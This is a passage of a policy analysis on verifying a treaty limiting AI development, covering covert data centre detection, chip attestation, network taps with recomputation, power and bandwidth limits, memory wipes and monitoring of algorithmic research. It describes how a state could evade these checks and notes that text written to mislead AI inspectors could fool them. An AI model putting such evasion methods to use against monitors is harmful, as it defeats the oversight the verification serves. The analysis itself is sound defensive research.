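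The most serious limit for a treaty is that the method works best on sites analysts already know about. The report concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Even these, according to the report, may be too generic to identify without a prior tip. Smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Software to search a whole country automatically is still mostly an idea.

China's data centre capacity is hard to estimate even though the country does not hide most of its data centres, which companies advertise and local officials boast about. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centres with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, but reported that published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing clusters as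 lower bounds because so much of the infrastructure is opaque.

Heat sensors may help. In March 2026 SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite that can detect heat differences at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists' report suggests that such images could show the warmth of roofs, chillers and electrical substations, but leaves this for future research. Heat would suggest that a building was in use, though factories give off heat too. Intelligence agencies have better sensors than commercial companies, but do not publish how well they work on data centres. Baker and colleagues list satellite images only as a supplement to their main verification methods.

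### How much power would a hidden project need?

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the computers at the Ulanqab site use 221 megawatts and provide 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, excluding cooling. At this rate, a covert project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 180 megawatts. A project with a million would need about 1.8 gigawatts, nearly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

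Epoch's figures for Horinger give about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. This ratio is a rough guide, since nobody outside the company has measured the site's power or counted its chips. Epoch calculated the number of chips partly from the power, so the ratio depends on its assumptions about which chips the site uses and how much electricity each one draws.

Newer chips usually do more calculations with the same electricity, so the same amount of compute needs a smaller building. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. A server with eight B200s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Nvidia says Rubin, its next generation, delivers 5.4 times the performance of Blackwell per megawatt. If training improved by the same factor, each H100-equivalent would need only about 0.13 kilowatts.

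| Chips | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents | Power for a million |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, at Horinger | About 210 MW | About 2.1 GW |
| Huawei Ascend, at Ulanqab | About 180 MW | About 1.8 GW |
| Nvidia B200 | About 70 MW | About 700 MW |
| Nvidia Rubin, if Nvidia's figure holds | About 13 MW | About 130 MW |

A project of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be well above the size at which satellite analysis works best if it used Huawei's current chips, but well below it if it used Rubin chips. Because computing capacity per megawatt varies so much between chips, it is risky to estimate a building's capacity from its power alone. An unexplained 50-megawatt site might contain about 28,000 H100-equivalents if it used the chips at Ulanqab, or about 70,000 if it used B200s.

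Newer data centres can be less efficient. Epoch expects the next building at Horinger to use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and its projection implies about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the figure for Ulanqab. The number may change because the building is unfinished, but Huawei's chips are made in less advanced factories than Nvidia's.

The weaknesses of the two methods therefore partly offset each other. Chips that a state makes for itself are hard to count, but if its factories are behind, the chips need a lot of electricity and large, visible buildings. The most efficient chips can fit in buildings that nobody would notice, but they come from a handful of foreign suppliers who keep records. Smuggling makes those records less useful. Epoch thinks about half the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were Blackwells, which are efficient and missing from the suppliers' records of legal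 sales to China. A closed state that also had the world's best chip factories would need neither conspicuous buildings nor foreign suppliers.

National electricity statistics would not reveal a covert project in a large country. China uses well over 1,000 gigawatts on average, so a 180-megawatt project would use less than 0.02% of that. Local evidence is more useful, because a site of that size needs a substation and power lines, or its own power plant. Readings from the local grid would be better still, but in a closed state the government owns the meters and could withhold or falsify the readings.

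### Many small sites

A state could spread its chips over many small buildings instead of one large one and connect them through the internet. Each site would train a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites would regularly exchange the resulting changes. Developers normally avoid this because internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre, so chips spend more time waiting.

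MIRI's draft treaty would ban spreading a large training run over small, unregistered sites. It counts chips as one group if they have a fast connection or work together on the same job, and its limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unregistered chips applies to the whole group. But an inspector who found one such site would have trouble proving that its chips were working with others elsewhere.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap. A researcher reviewed published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator to predict how well it would work at larger scales. The study led MIRI to add a memory limit, under which owners would also have to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. According to the simulator, this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly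 training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites, because each site could hold fewer chips.

The study estimates that the network would have tens of thousands of sites, all of which would need technicians for installation and repairs. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret. Governments would have located most chips when the agreement began, leaving few to distribute among hidden sites. A technician might report the network in return for a reward and protection. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites and look for traffic linking them to others.

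The estimate is an extrapolation, since the simulator predicts results for training runs larger than any in the published experiments. Better methods of distributed training could reduce the cost further. The other safeguards also rely on the country being fairly open. A criminal group would have to hide its network from the local police, but a government would control the police, the telephone companies and many of the buildings. It could also refuse or delay inspections. The record of chip smuggling to China suggests that the first count could miss hundreds of thousands of chips.

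The number of people needed is a more durable obstacle to secrecy. Even a regime that has replaced its clerks and police officers with AI needs people to install servers and change broken parts, unless it also has very capable robots. Tens of thousands of sites would give outsiders as many chances to learn about the project, but only if a technician could get a message out safely.

Medium-sized sites may be harder to deal with than very large or very small ones. They need far fewer technicians than a network of tiny sites, and they can fit in ordinary buildings that a satellite analyst has no reason to examine. Even one such site would violate MIRI's limits, but under a looser cap that allowed them, inspectors would have to prove that several were working together.

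## Can hardware show what a declared data centre is doing?

Inspectors who have counted the chips in a declared data centre cannot tell by looking what the chips are doing. Engineers have therefore proposed chips that report on their own work and separate devices that record the data going in and out. Both would have to work even if the state that owns the data centre (the operator) wants to cheat and the state checking it (the verifier) wants to steal the operator's secrets.

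### Chips that report on themselves

A chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity, location or software. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip and publishes a matching public key. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of it. The chip signs the hash with its secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that a genuine chip signed the statement and that the hash matches that of an approved program.

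Location reports rely on timing. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip moved from Singapore to Beijing would need about 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Slow cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

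*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the timing method with a low-tech alternative in which inspectors count the chips and set up security cameras. The timing method needs no site visits and reveals only roughly where a chip is. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in that chip's place.

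Location reports would help more against smuggling between countries than against cheating inside one. An extra millisecond of delay corresponds to 150 kilometres, so the method could easily miss a move from a declared data centre to a secret one in the next city.

Attestation can also cover the work a chip does. Some recent chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. An outsider can use a signed statement from that area to check which model produced a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as feasible in the near term, because cloud companies already have suitable hardware and could adapt it within two or three years if a regulator required it. But Google and Amazon did not yet offer it in their main services for running models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented any use of it. A closed state would therefore have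 to adopt a technique that companies in open countries have hardly begun to use for this purpose.

A more ambitious proposal is to build the limits into the hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits next to an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, or decide which other chips it may connect to. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open the case. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published 17 months later, describes the broader FlexHEG framework as still at an early design stage.

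### Neither side can trust the other's chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location. It also cited American experts as saying that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

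The regulator published no technical evidence with its complaint, but a verification agreement would make the worry harder to dismiss. A location report is useful to a foreign government because it reveals where a chip is, and that also alarms the chip's owner. The owner would have even more reason to worry about a processor that can disconnect a chip from its neighbours, especially if the country's police depended on the chips.

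The verifier has the opposite problem with chips made in the inspected state. An attestation is only as reliable as the company that installed the key, and a closed government could order a domestic company to hand over its keys or build a chip that signs false statements. Huawei is already the main source of new AI compute in China, so American officials would have to rely on its keys for a growing share of the chips there.

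Opening up a few chips would not prove to either side that the hardware is free of sabotage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (MIRI working paper, June 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because the components and layout stayed the same, the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival countries could both trust, but according to Cankaya they failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

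Cankaya therefore recommends that each side use its own devices to check the other's, instead of relying on chips that both sides trust. The only shared parts would be simple enough for both to inspect.

### Record everything, then check a little

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking a training run from its records. The developer should save its training code, the order in which the model saw its data, and regular snapshots of the model's weights. A verifier could then have a secure group of computers repeat parts of the run to see whether they led from one snapshot to the next. The developer would not have to show anyone the model or the data, but both sides would have to trust those computers.

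Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a way to record a data centre's traffic without shared trust in any processor. Combined with the facility in Cankaya's working paper, it would work as follows:

1. Inspectors attach a network tap to every cable that connects a group of chips to the outside. For inference, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips. The tap reads a copy of the traffic from an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together.
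2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data and sends the verifier only the hash. The operator receives a copy of the tap's signal and computes the same hash, to make sure that the tap is not sending out anything else.
3. The operator stores the original data, or keeps the means to reproduce it, along with a log of what the chips were supposedly doing. If it changes the data later, the hash will no longer match.
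4. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, perhaps months later. The operator has to put the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data centre.
5. The facility contains at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers. The operator trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each group repeats the computation and compares the result with the record.
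6. If the groups agree, the facility releases a very short verdict to both sides. If they disagree, it releases nothing, and the two governments have to investigate.

The facility can repeat the computations on ordinary AI chips, even if nobody trusts those chips. A much simpler device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the answer that the operator recorded. Without that answer, a corrupted chip can pass the check only by doing the calculation correctly.

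Much of the equipment exists in some form. Germany's stock exchange operator, for example, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its network in Frankfurt. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya aims for the whole system to add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built it yet.

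### Can a computer repeat a calculation exactly?

Recomputation works best if rerunning an honest computation gives exactly the same result. But AI chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, so two honest runs can differ in the last few digits. If the verifier had to accept small differences, a cheat could blame a suspicious result on rounding or hide a message in the digits.

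*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), another of Cankaya's papers, concludes that the differences are predictable. If the operator records a few details, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together, another computer can reproduce the result to the last digit. Cankaya demonstrated this on a small open model, Qwen3 4B, with software that was not built for speed. Large models would need a faster version.

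Even exact recomputation would not show why a mismatch occurred. A broken memory chip, a cosmic ray or a bug could change a result as easily as cheating could. If the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, false alarms would soon destroy the agreement, but if it accepted every excuse, it would not deter cheating. Cankaya suggests testing the system for false alarms in advance and agreeing on a series of steps for investigating the remaining mismatches, but the working paper does not specify those steps. This omission matters because American officials misread Saddam Hussein's obstruction even in a much less technical dispute.

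Some rules also require judgement to check. Confirming that a data centre ran only approved models is simple, because the facility can compare each model with a list. Deciding whether someone used an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, is much harder. Cankaya would have AI inspectors read the sampled material inside the facility. Text written to mislead these inspectors could fool them, and researchers have not shown that they can withstand a determined government.

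### How much cheating would sampling catch?

If the verifier checks each computation with probability *s*, and the operator falsifies the records of *n* computations, the chance of catching at least one is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If the facility repeats one computation in a million, the chance of detection would be 63% with a million false computations and 95% with three million. As with Baker's random checks on chips, the number of checks needed to catch a given proportion of false records hardly depends on the size of the site.

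The three million computations that could be missed are each tiny. A model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and producing one with 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The table shows how much forbidden arithmetic an operator could expect to hide if each false record covered one computation of that size.

| Share of computations checked | False ones that give a 95% chance of detection | Arithmetic in those false ones |
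|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 3 million | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| One in a trillion | 3 trillion | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |

Checking only one in a billion computations would probably expose the operator long before it reached 10²² FLOP, the lower threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Even if repeating a computation took a hundred times as much computing power as the original, checking one in a million would use only 0.01% of the data centre's capacity.

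Sampling also works well against governments that want to cheat without being noticed. A state secretly breaking an agreement may be exposed by its first mistake, whereas an ordinary hacker can fail many times and keep trying. However, the state could first practise at home on a copy of the equipment.

The calculation assumes that the forbidden work leaves a false record. An operator would do better to leave no record, by running a hidden job on spare capacity and getting the results out without using a tapped cable.

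### Work that leaves no record

A verifier can look for hidden work by measuring a data centre's electricity use. If the data centre uses much more power than its declared work requires, the extra power may have gone into something else. But the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses how far a verifier can narrow this range. The verifier could find out how much energy the declared work needs by repeating it on its own hardware. However, the operator chooses how to run the hidden job, including the number format, and the verifier cannot measure that job's efficiency.

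Lucid Computing, a start-up, is planning a trial that should give some idea of the accuracy to expect. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target error of 10% or less for estimating an H100's computing from its power use. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a consistent 10% error would equal the computing of 10,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days at the rate given earlier. Power readings therefore seem more useful for confirming other evidence than for enforcing a strict limit on their own.

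The verifier could also try to recognise training from patterns of chip activity, such as power use and temperature. This works on today's systems when nobody is trying to deceive the verifier. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult against a state that is trying to deceive, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the patterns for training and inference may become more alike as the two converge.

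Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting how quickly data can move. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates to its weights, but inference mostly sends out text, which is very little data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else.

Suppose each group could send 10 megabytes a second. At four bytes per token, that is enough for about 2.5 million tokens a second. But an update of a trillion bytes, roughly the size needed for a model with a trillion weights, would take about 28 hours to send, compared with 20 seconds over a standard 400-gigabit data-centre link.

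The limit reveals nothing about the operator's models or customers, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could impose it with small changes to existing equipment. It would be inconvenient for services that move a lot of data, such as video generation. Its effect on training is less certain because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If a developer could compress the trillion-byte update a hundredfold, sending it would take only 17 minutes. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* therefore examines how well the limits work against low-communication training. They may work least well on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that consists largely of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that communication limits might slow it very little.

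A hidden job could also send data by radio signals or through the building's power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, the trillion-byte update would take about 250 years to send.

The same leak would be far more serious in the other direction, from the sealed facility to the verifier. A ten-page description of a new training method could leak in about four minutes. Cankaya therefore wants far stricter protection for the facility, where leaking even a few bits might matter, than for the rest of the data centre. The facility might need only three racks of computers, which would make the stricter protection more practical.

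### Wiping the memory

Chips that are secretly training a model have to store their progress somewhere. The verifier could erase that progress by regularly making the operator overwrite all the memory. To check that the operator has done this, the verifier sends it a random number and a recipe for turning that number into enough data to fill the memory, then asks for the contents of a few randomly chosen locations. If the operator has kept something else in one of those locations, it has to recompute the missing data, and the recipe is designed so that this takes longer than the time allowed for an answer.

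Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports the first trials. Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, began with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then ran tests on Nvidia H200s. The processor in its tests could perform about 40,900 steps of the recipe within the one-millisecond limit for answering. Amodo made sure that replacing a missing piece of data would take at least 65,536 steps on that processor.

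Amodo scaled up these results to estimate that wiping the working memory in one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. In one test, a disk that the manufacturer rated at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160. Amodo corrected its first published times because it had left out part of the security requirement. It expects less than one gibibyte would remain unwiped if it could strip the operating system down far enough.

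A daily wipe of 43 minutes would use about 3% of the operator's computing time, while one that took 24 hours would use all of it. An agreement would probably have to ban disks inside the monitored groups or keep them where the verifier could control them separately.

Wiping and bandwidth limits work better together. A group limited to 10 megabytes a second could receive at most 864 gigabytes in a day, less than one full update to the trillion-weight model. But the operator would need a faster link to reload the approved model after each wipe, since loading a trillion bytes through the slow link would take 28 hours. The verifier would have to make sure that only approved models came through the fast link.

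### Proofs that reveal less

Recomputation requires the operator to put its models, and possibly its citizens' messages, into a room with foreign computers. A regime that uses AI for surveillance might refuse even if nothing could leave the room. Some researchers are looking for evidence that the operator could provide without exposing this material.

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose checking whether the work divides into small, separate jobs instead of checking its content. Inference does divide this way. Given the finished model, a computer can reproduce any one answer from a few megabytes of text with a modest amount of calculation. Frontier training does not, because each step depends on the results of all earlier steps. The model and its training records may take up ten terabytes or more, millions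 of times as much data as a conversation.

An operator could therefore agree to show that its work consisted only of small, separate jobs. This would show the verifier that the data centre was not doing frontier training, without requiring the operator to reveal confidential information or stop inference. The evidence would show how the chips were used but not the purpose of the work, so a data centre could pass the test while producing material that someone used to train a model elsewhere.

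Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less in some respects. They show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. An operator could prove that a particular model had produced a particular answer without showing anyone the model's weights, though most current versions reveal the model's general design, such as the number of layers.

The disadvantage is that a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers. Cankaya's paper lists two systems from 2024. One took about an hour, 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory to prove a calculation of 189 million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The other, built for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The A100 would probably need less than half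 a second to do the same work without a proof, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

Proving only a sample of computations makes an overhead of that size more manageable. If a data centre used 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, and each proof took 2,000 times as much work as the original computation, it could prove one computation in two million. An operator would have a 95% chance of being caught after about six million false computations. This assumes the 2024 figures also apply to larger models and to text produced one token at a time, which may be optimistic.

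*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) combined proofs with sampling for models of up to 70 billion weights. The paper states that the proof covers a simplified version of the calculation that uses whole numbers, and it has not shown that every calculation the proof would accept gives the same text. The proof also does not show that the original calculation ran on a particular chip at a particular time, so the verifier would still need taps, or something like them, to connect the proof to what had happened in the building.

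### How ready is the technology?

Three reports seem to disagree about how close this kind of verification is to working. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is the most optimistic. It finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One of its schemes for data centres needs special monitoring hardware on site and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where confidential checks could take place. The report is less optimistic about regulating AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

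In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. They were still hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do the job of a missing device.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own. Three rely on hardware, namely security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every practical problem they identify, but they expect that states could get round the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could begin much sooner.

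The reports mostly answer different questions, so it is possible to agree with both. Harack and colleagues ask whether existing science is good enough, while Baker and colleagues ask whether the equipment would survive an attack by a government. The short-term alternatives in the other two reports would work poorly in a closed state, which would resist the physical access that Scher and Thiergart rely on and could punish people who might talk to outsiders.

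Progress since then has been uneven. Amodo regularly assesses the field in its Verification SitRep. According to Lucid Computing's summary, the SitRep finds significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation but grades most of the work needed to turn them into a usable system as not on track, including securing the computers that repeat the computations, making sure that taps are correctly installed, and physical security. Nobody had begun to test a complete recomputation system by attacking it.

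Two trials may improve this record. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that will combine network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid's trial will use two servers with 16 H100s in total, at a research institute that receives government funding. The institute will plan its own attacks on the system, without showing Lucid the plan, and will publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid hopes to finish within 18 months. It says the result will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

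*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by Tom Milton, estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work on verification full-time, and that technical research for international agreements has cost less than £15 million so far. Milton runs Amodo and was asking the British government to invest in the field, so he has an interest in making it look neglected. But even ten times that amount would buy fewer than 7,000 H100s at the price implied by MIRI's draft. Progress may therefore be slow more because of a lack of money than because the problem is hard. More money would pay for prototypes, but testing them against the skills of a major intelligence agency might still take years.

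### When the inspectors have to leave

All of these methods check only chips that the verifier already knows about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared compute from the scope of their tap design, and even a perfect record of one data centre would not reveal another one nearby.

The methods that avoid trusted chips also depend heavily on access to the building. Cankaya's plan requires the verifier to watch continuously who enters the data centre and which machines they touch. The verifier would also need sensors to detect suspicious radio signals, and inspectors to guard the cables and the outside of the building. Inspectors would have to take randomly chosen components to a laboratory for examination. In its draft treaty, MIRI hopes that tamper-resistant devices will eventually replace some inspections, but Cankaya doubts they will be reliable enough in the near future, if ever.

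A closed state can end this access at any time. If it expelled the inspectors and disconnected the taps, the hashes would stop arriving and the verifier would know immediately that something was wrong, but the operator would still have the chips and could use them for anything. The state might also interrupt the monitoring less provocatively, for example through a long repair or a fire in the room that held the sealed facility.

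A FlexHEG might keep enforcing a limit after the inspectors had left, until someone found a way to open it safely. That is a strong reason to keep developing built-in limits despite the problem of trust. But a ruler who accepted them would be letting a foreign-approved device restrict, and perhaps destroy, the chips that kept him in power. He might find a resident inspector easier to accept, because he could send the inspector home at any time.

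## Could secret AI research be detected?

Inspectors can count chips and monitor cables, but a better way of training AI may exist only as code and a few pages of notes. A closed state could develop one in an ordinary office and use it to get more out of its hidden chips. This kind of improvement, which researchers call algorithmic progress, gradually weakens any fixed limit on compute.

### How a compute limit weakens

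Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly two to six times a year. One of four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to sixty times a year. A tenfold gain would take about two years at the low end of that range and less than seven months at the high end.

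If researchers made training ten times more efficient, a model that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of the largest training runs in 2025, would take 10²⁵. The table uses the chip speeds given earlier.

| Hidden chips | Time to train the model with old methods | Time with methods ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | About 8 years | About 9.5 months |
| 10,000 H100s | About 9.5 months | About a month |
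| 100,000 H100s | About a month | About 3 days |

Few governments would start a secret training run that took eight years, but many might start one that took nine months.

MIRI's draft treaty would have the same problem. It would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, and with the better methods those chips would match a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months instead of five years. Scher and colleagues assume that owners would run the chips more efficiently, with a less precise number format. On that assumption, the better methods would cut the time from two years to about ten weeks.

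Governments could respond by making the limits ten times stricter. A treaty could easily lower the ceiling on training from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but lowering the limit on unmonitored chips to match would allow each owner only one or two. Scher and colleagues think 10,000 chips in one place are probably fairly easy to find, but groups of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

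### What an invention costs

If research needed thousands of chips, a limit on chips would restrict research too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on 36 innovations used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he added up the computation used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the speed of the hardware. A few papers gave too little information for one or both figures.

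Half of the 36 innovations would have been possible for a team with only eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed a lot of hardware for short tests. In a post on covert projects, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared the results with the limits in its own draft treaty. About two-thirds of the innovations used less computing power than 16 H100s supply, and about two-thirds used less than 10²² FLOP. Even perfectly enforced chip limits would have blocked only about a third of the innovations.

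The study probably understates how much computing power the researchers used. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and Barnett did not count earlier work that an innovation built on or later work that confirmed it at a larger scale. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nor did he include what developers do to a model after its initial training, which has become a major source of progress. But the researchers had little reason to save computing power. Under a strict limit, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

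The computation needed for research is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A limit of 16 chips would then block much more research than in the past, but only if the state obeyed it. The guess in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide. A state that had hidden 10,000 could run ten experiments of the projected 2028 size at once.

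### Advances that look small in small tests

A study of where past efficiency gains came from is more encouraging for verifiers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of that period. Their results, combined with published estimates for innovations they had not tested, explained a gain of less than 100-fold for models of that size.

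Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the small experiments, it needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated that an early version of the Transformer had about a 350-fold advantage. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. That is close to the 90% that one reader of Plan A suggested.

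The Transformer nevertheless took little compute to invent. Barnett estimates that all the training runs in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in less than two hours. A hidden team could therefore make an equally important discovery without breaking MIRI's chip limit, but it might not realise the discovery's importance until it had tested the idea on a much larger model. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could make such advances harder to recognise as well as to use.

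This result is less certain than the one about the cost of invention. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the 350-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning heavily to improve models' reasoning.

Past research may also be a poor guide to research under a treaty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers were building ever larger models. A covert project with few chips would look for methods that work well with few chips. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, since the leading companies have never had much reason to look for them.

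### Auditors, watch lists and approved methods

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and improvements in AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments had to monitor and which they had to ban.

Inspectors would check compliance partly by working inside organisations that might be tempted to break the rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute post gives the example of OpenAI, which would stop developing smarter models and sell products that use existing ones, while a few American and Chinese auditors stayed in the company to check that it complied. The precedent is the American nuclear industry, where every power plant has two resident government inspectors.

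Under the treaty, inspectors would also interview researchers and monitor where they lived and worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The post's gut estimate is that algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the top 500 stopped work. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre began doing for Soviet weapons scientists in 1994.

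A watch list would be hard to keep up to date in a closed state. Scher and colleagues reached their figure of 5,000 partly by counting the contributors that companies list in their technical reports. Three Chinese models account for 544 of those names. A regime could stop publishing the names and train new researchers unknown abroad. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and few people would confess to secret work in front of an official who could imprison them.

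Barnett thinks the small number of top researchers would make secret research easier to detect, because a government could hardly recruit many of them without someone noticing. But he expects that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research. A state with no secret programme would also struggle to prove that it had none if it refused to let inspectors into its buildings.

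The third safeguard is a list of approved techniques. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to give inspectors all the code, and software would probably check it against the list. The list would include all the major methods known when the treaty began, so a covert team could not test its discoveries at scale on declared chips without being detected. In a closed state, inspectors would need taps and recomputation to confirm that the code they received was the code that ran.

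The list of approved code depends less on what people are willing to say than the other two safeguards do. It would still miss small experiments and anything run on hidden chips. It might also miss improvements in training data, since developers can run the same approved code on better data.

MIRI presents this as unfinished work. The post's author admits to lacking "a good, specific, and operationalized definition" of restricted research and has not settled on a way to verify the ban. This gap is serious because the Biological Weapons Convention also depended on a distinction that outsiders could not check. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but are less confident that agencies would notice a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers.

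### When AI does the research

The plan to track a few hundred researchers assumes that people do most of the important work. The post's author thought AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress, but warned that this could change. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has since estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of its internal AI research and development"). Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise.

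Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff and AI systems had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how much the AI had done. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

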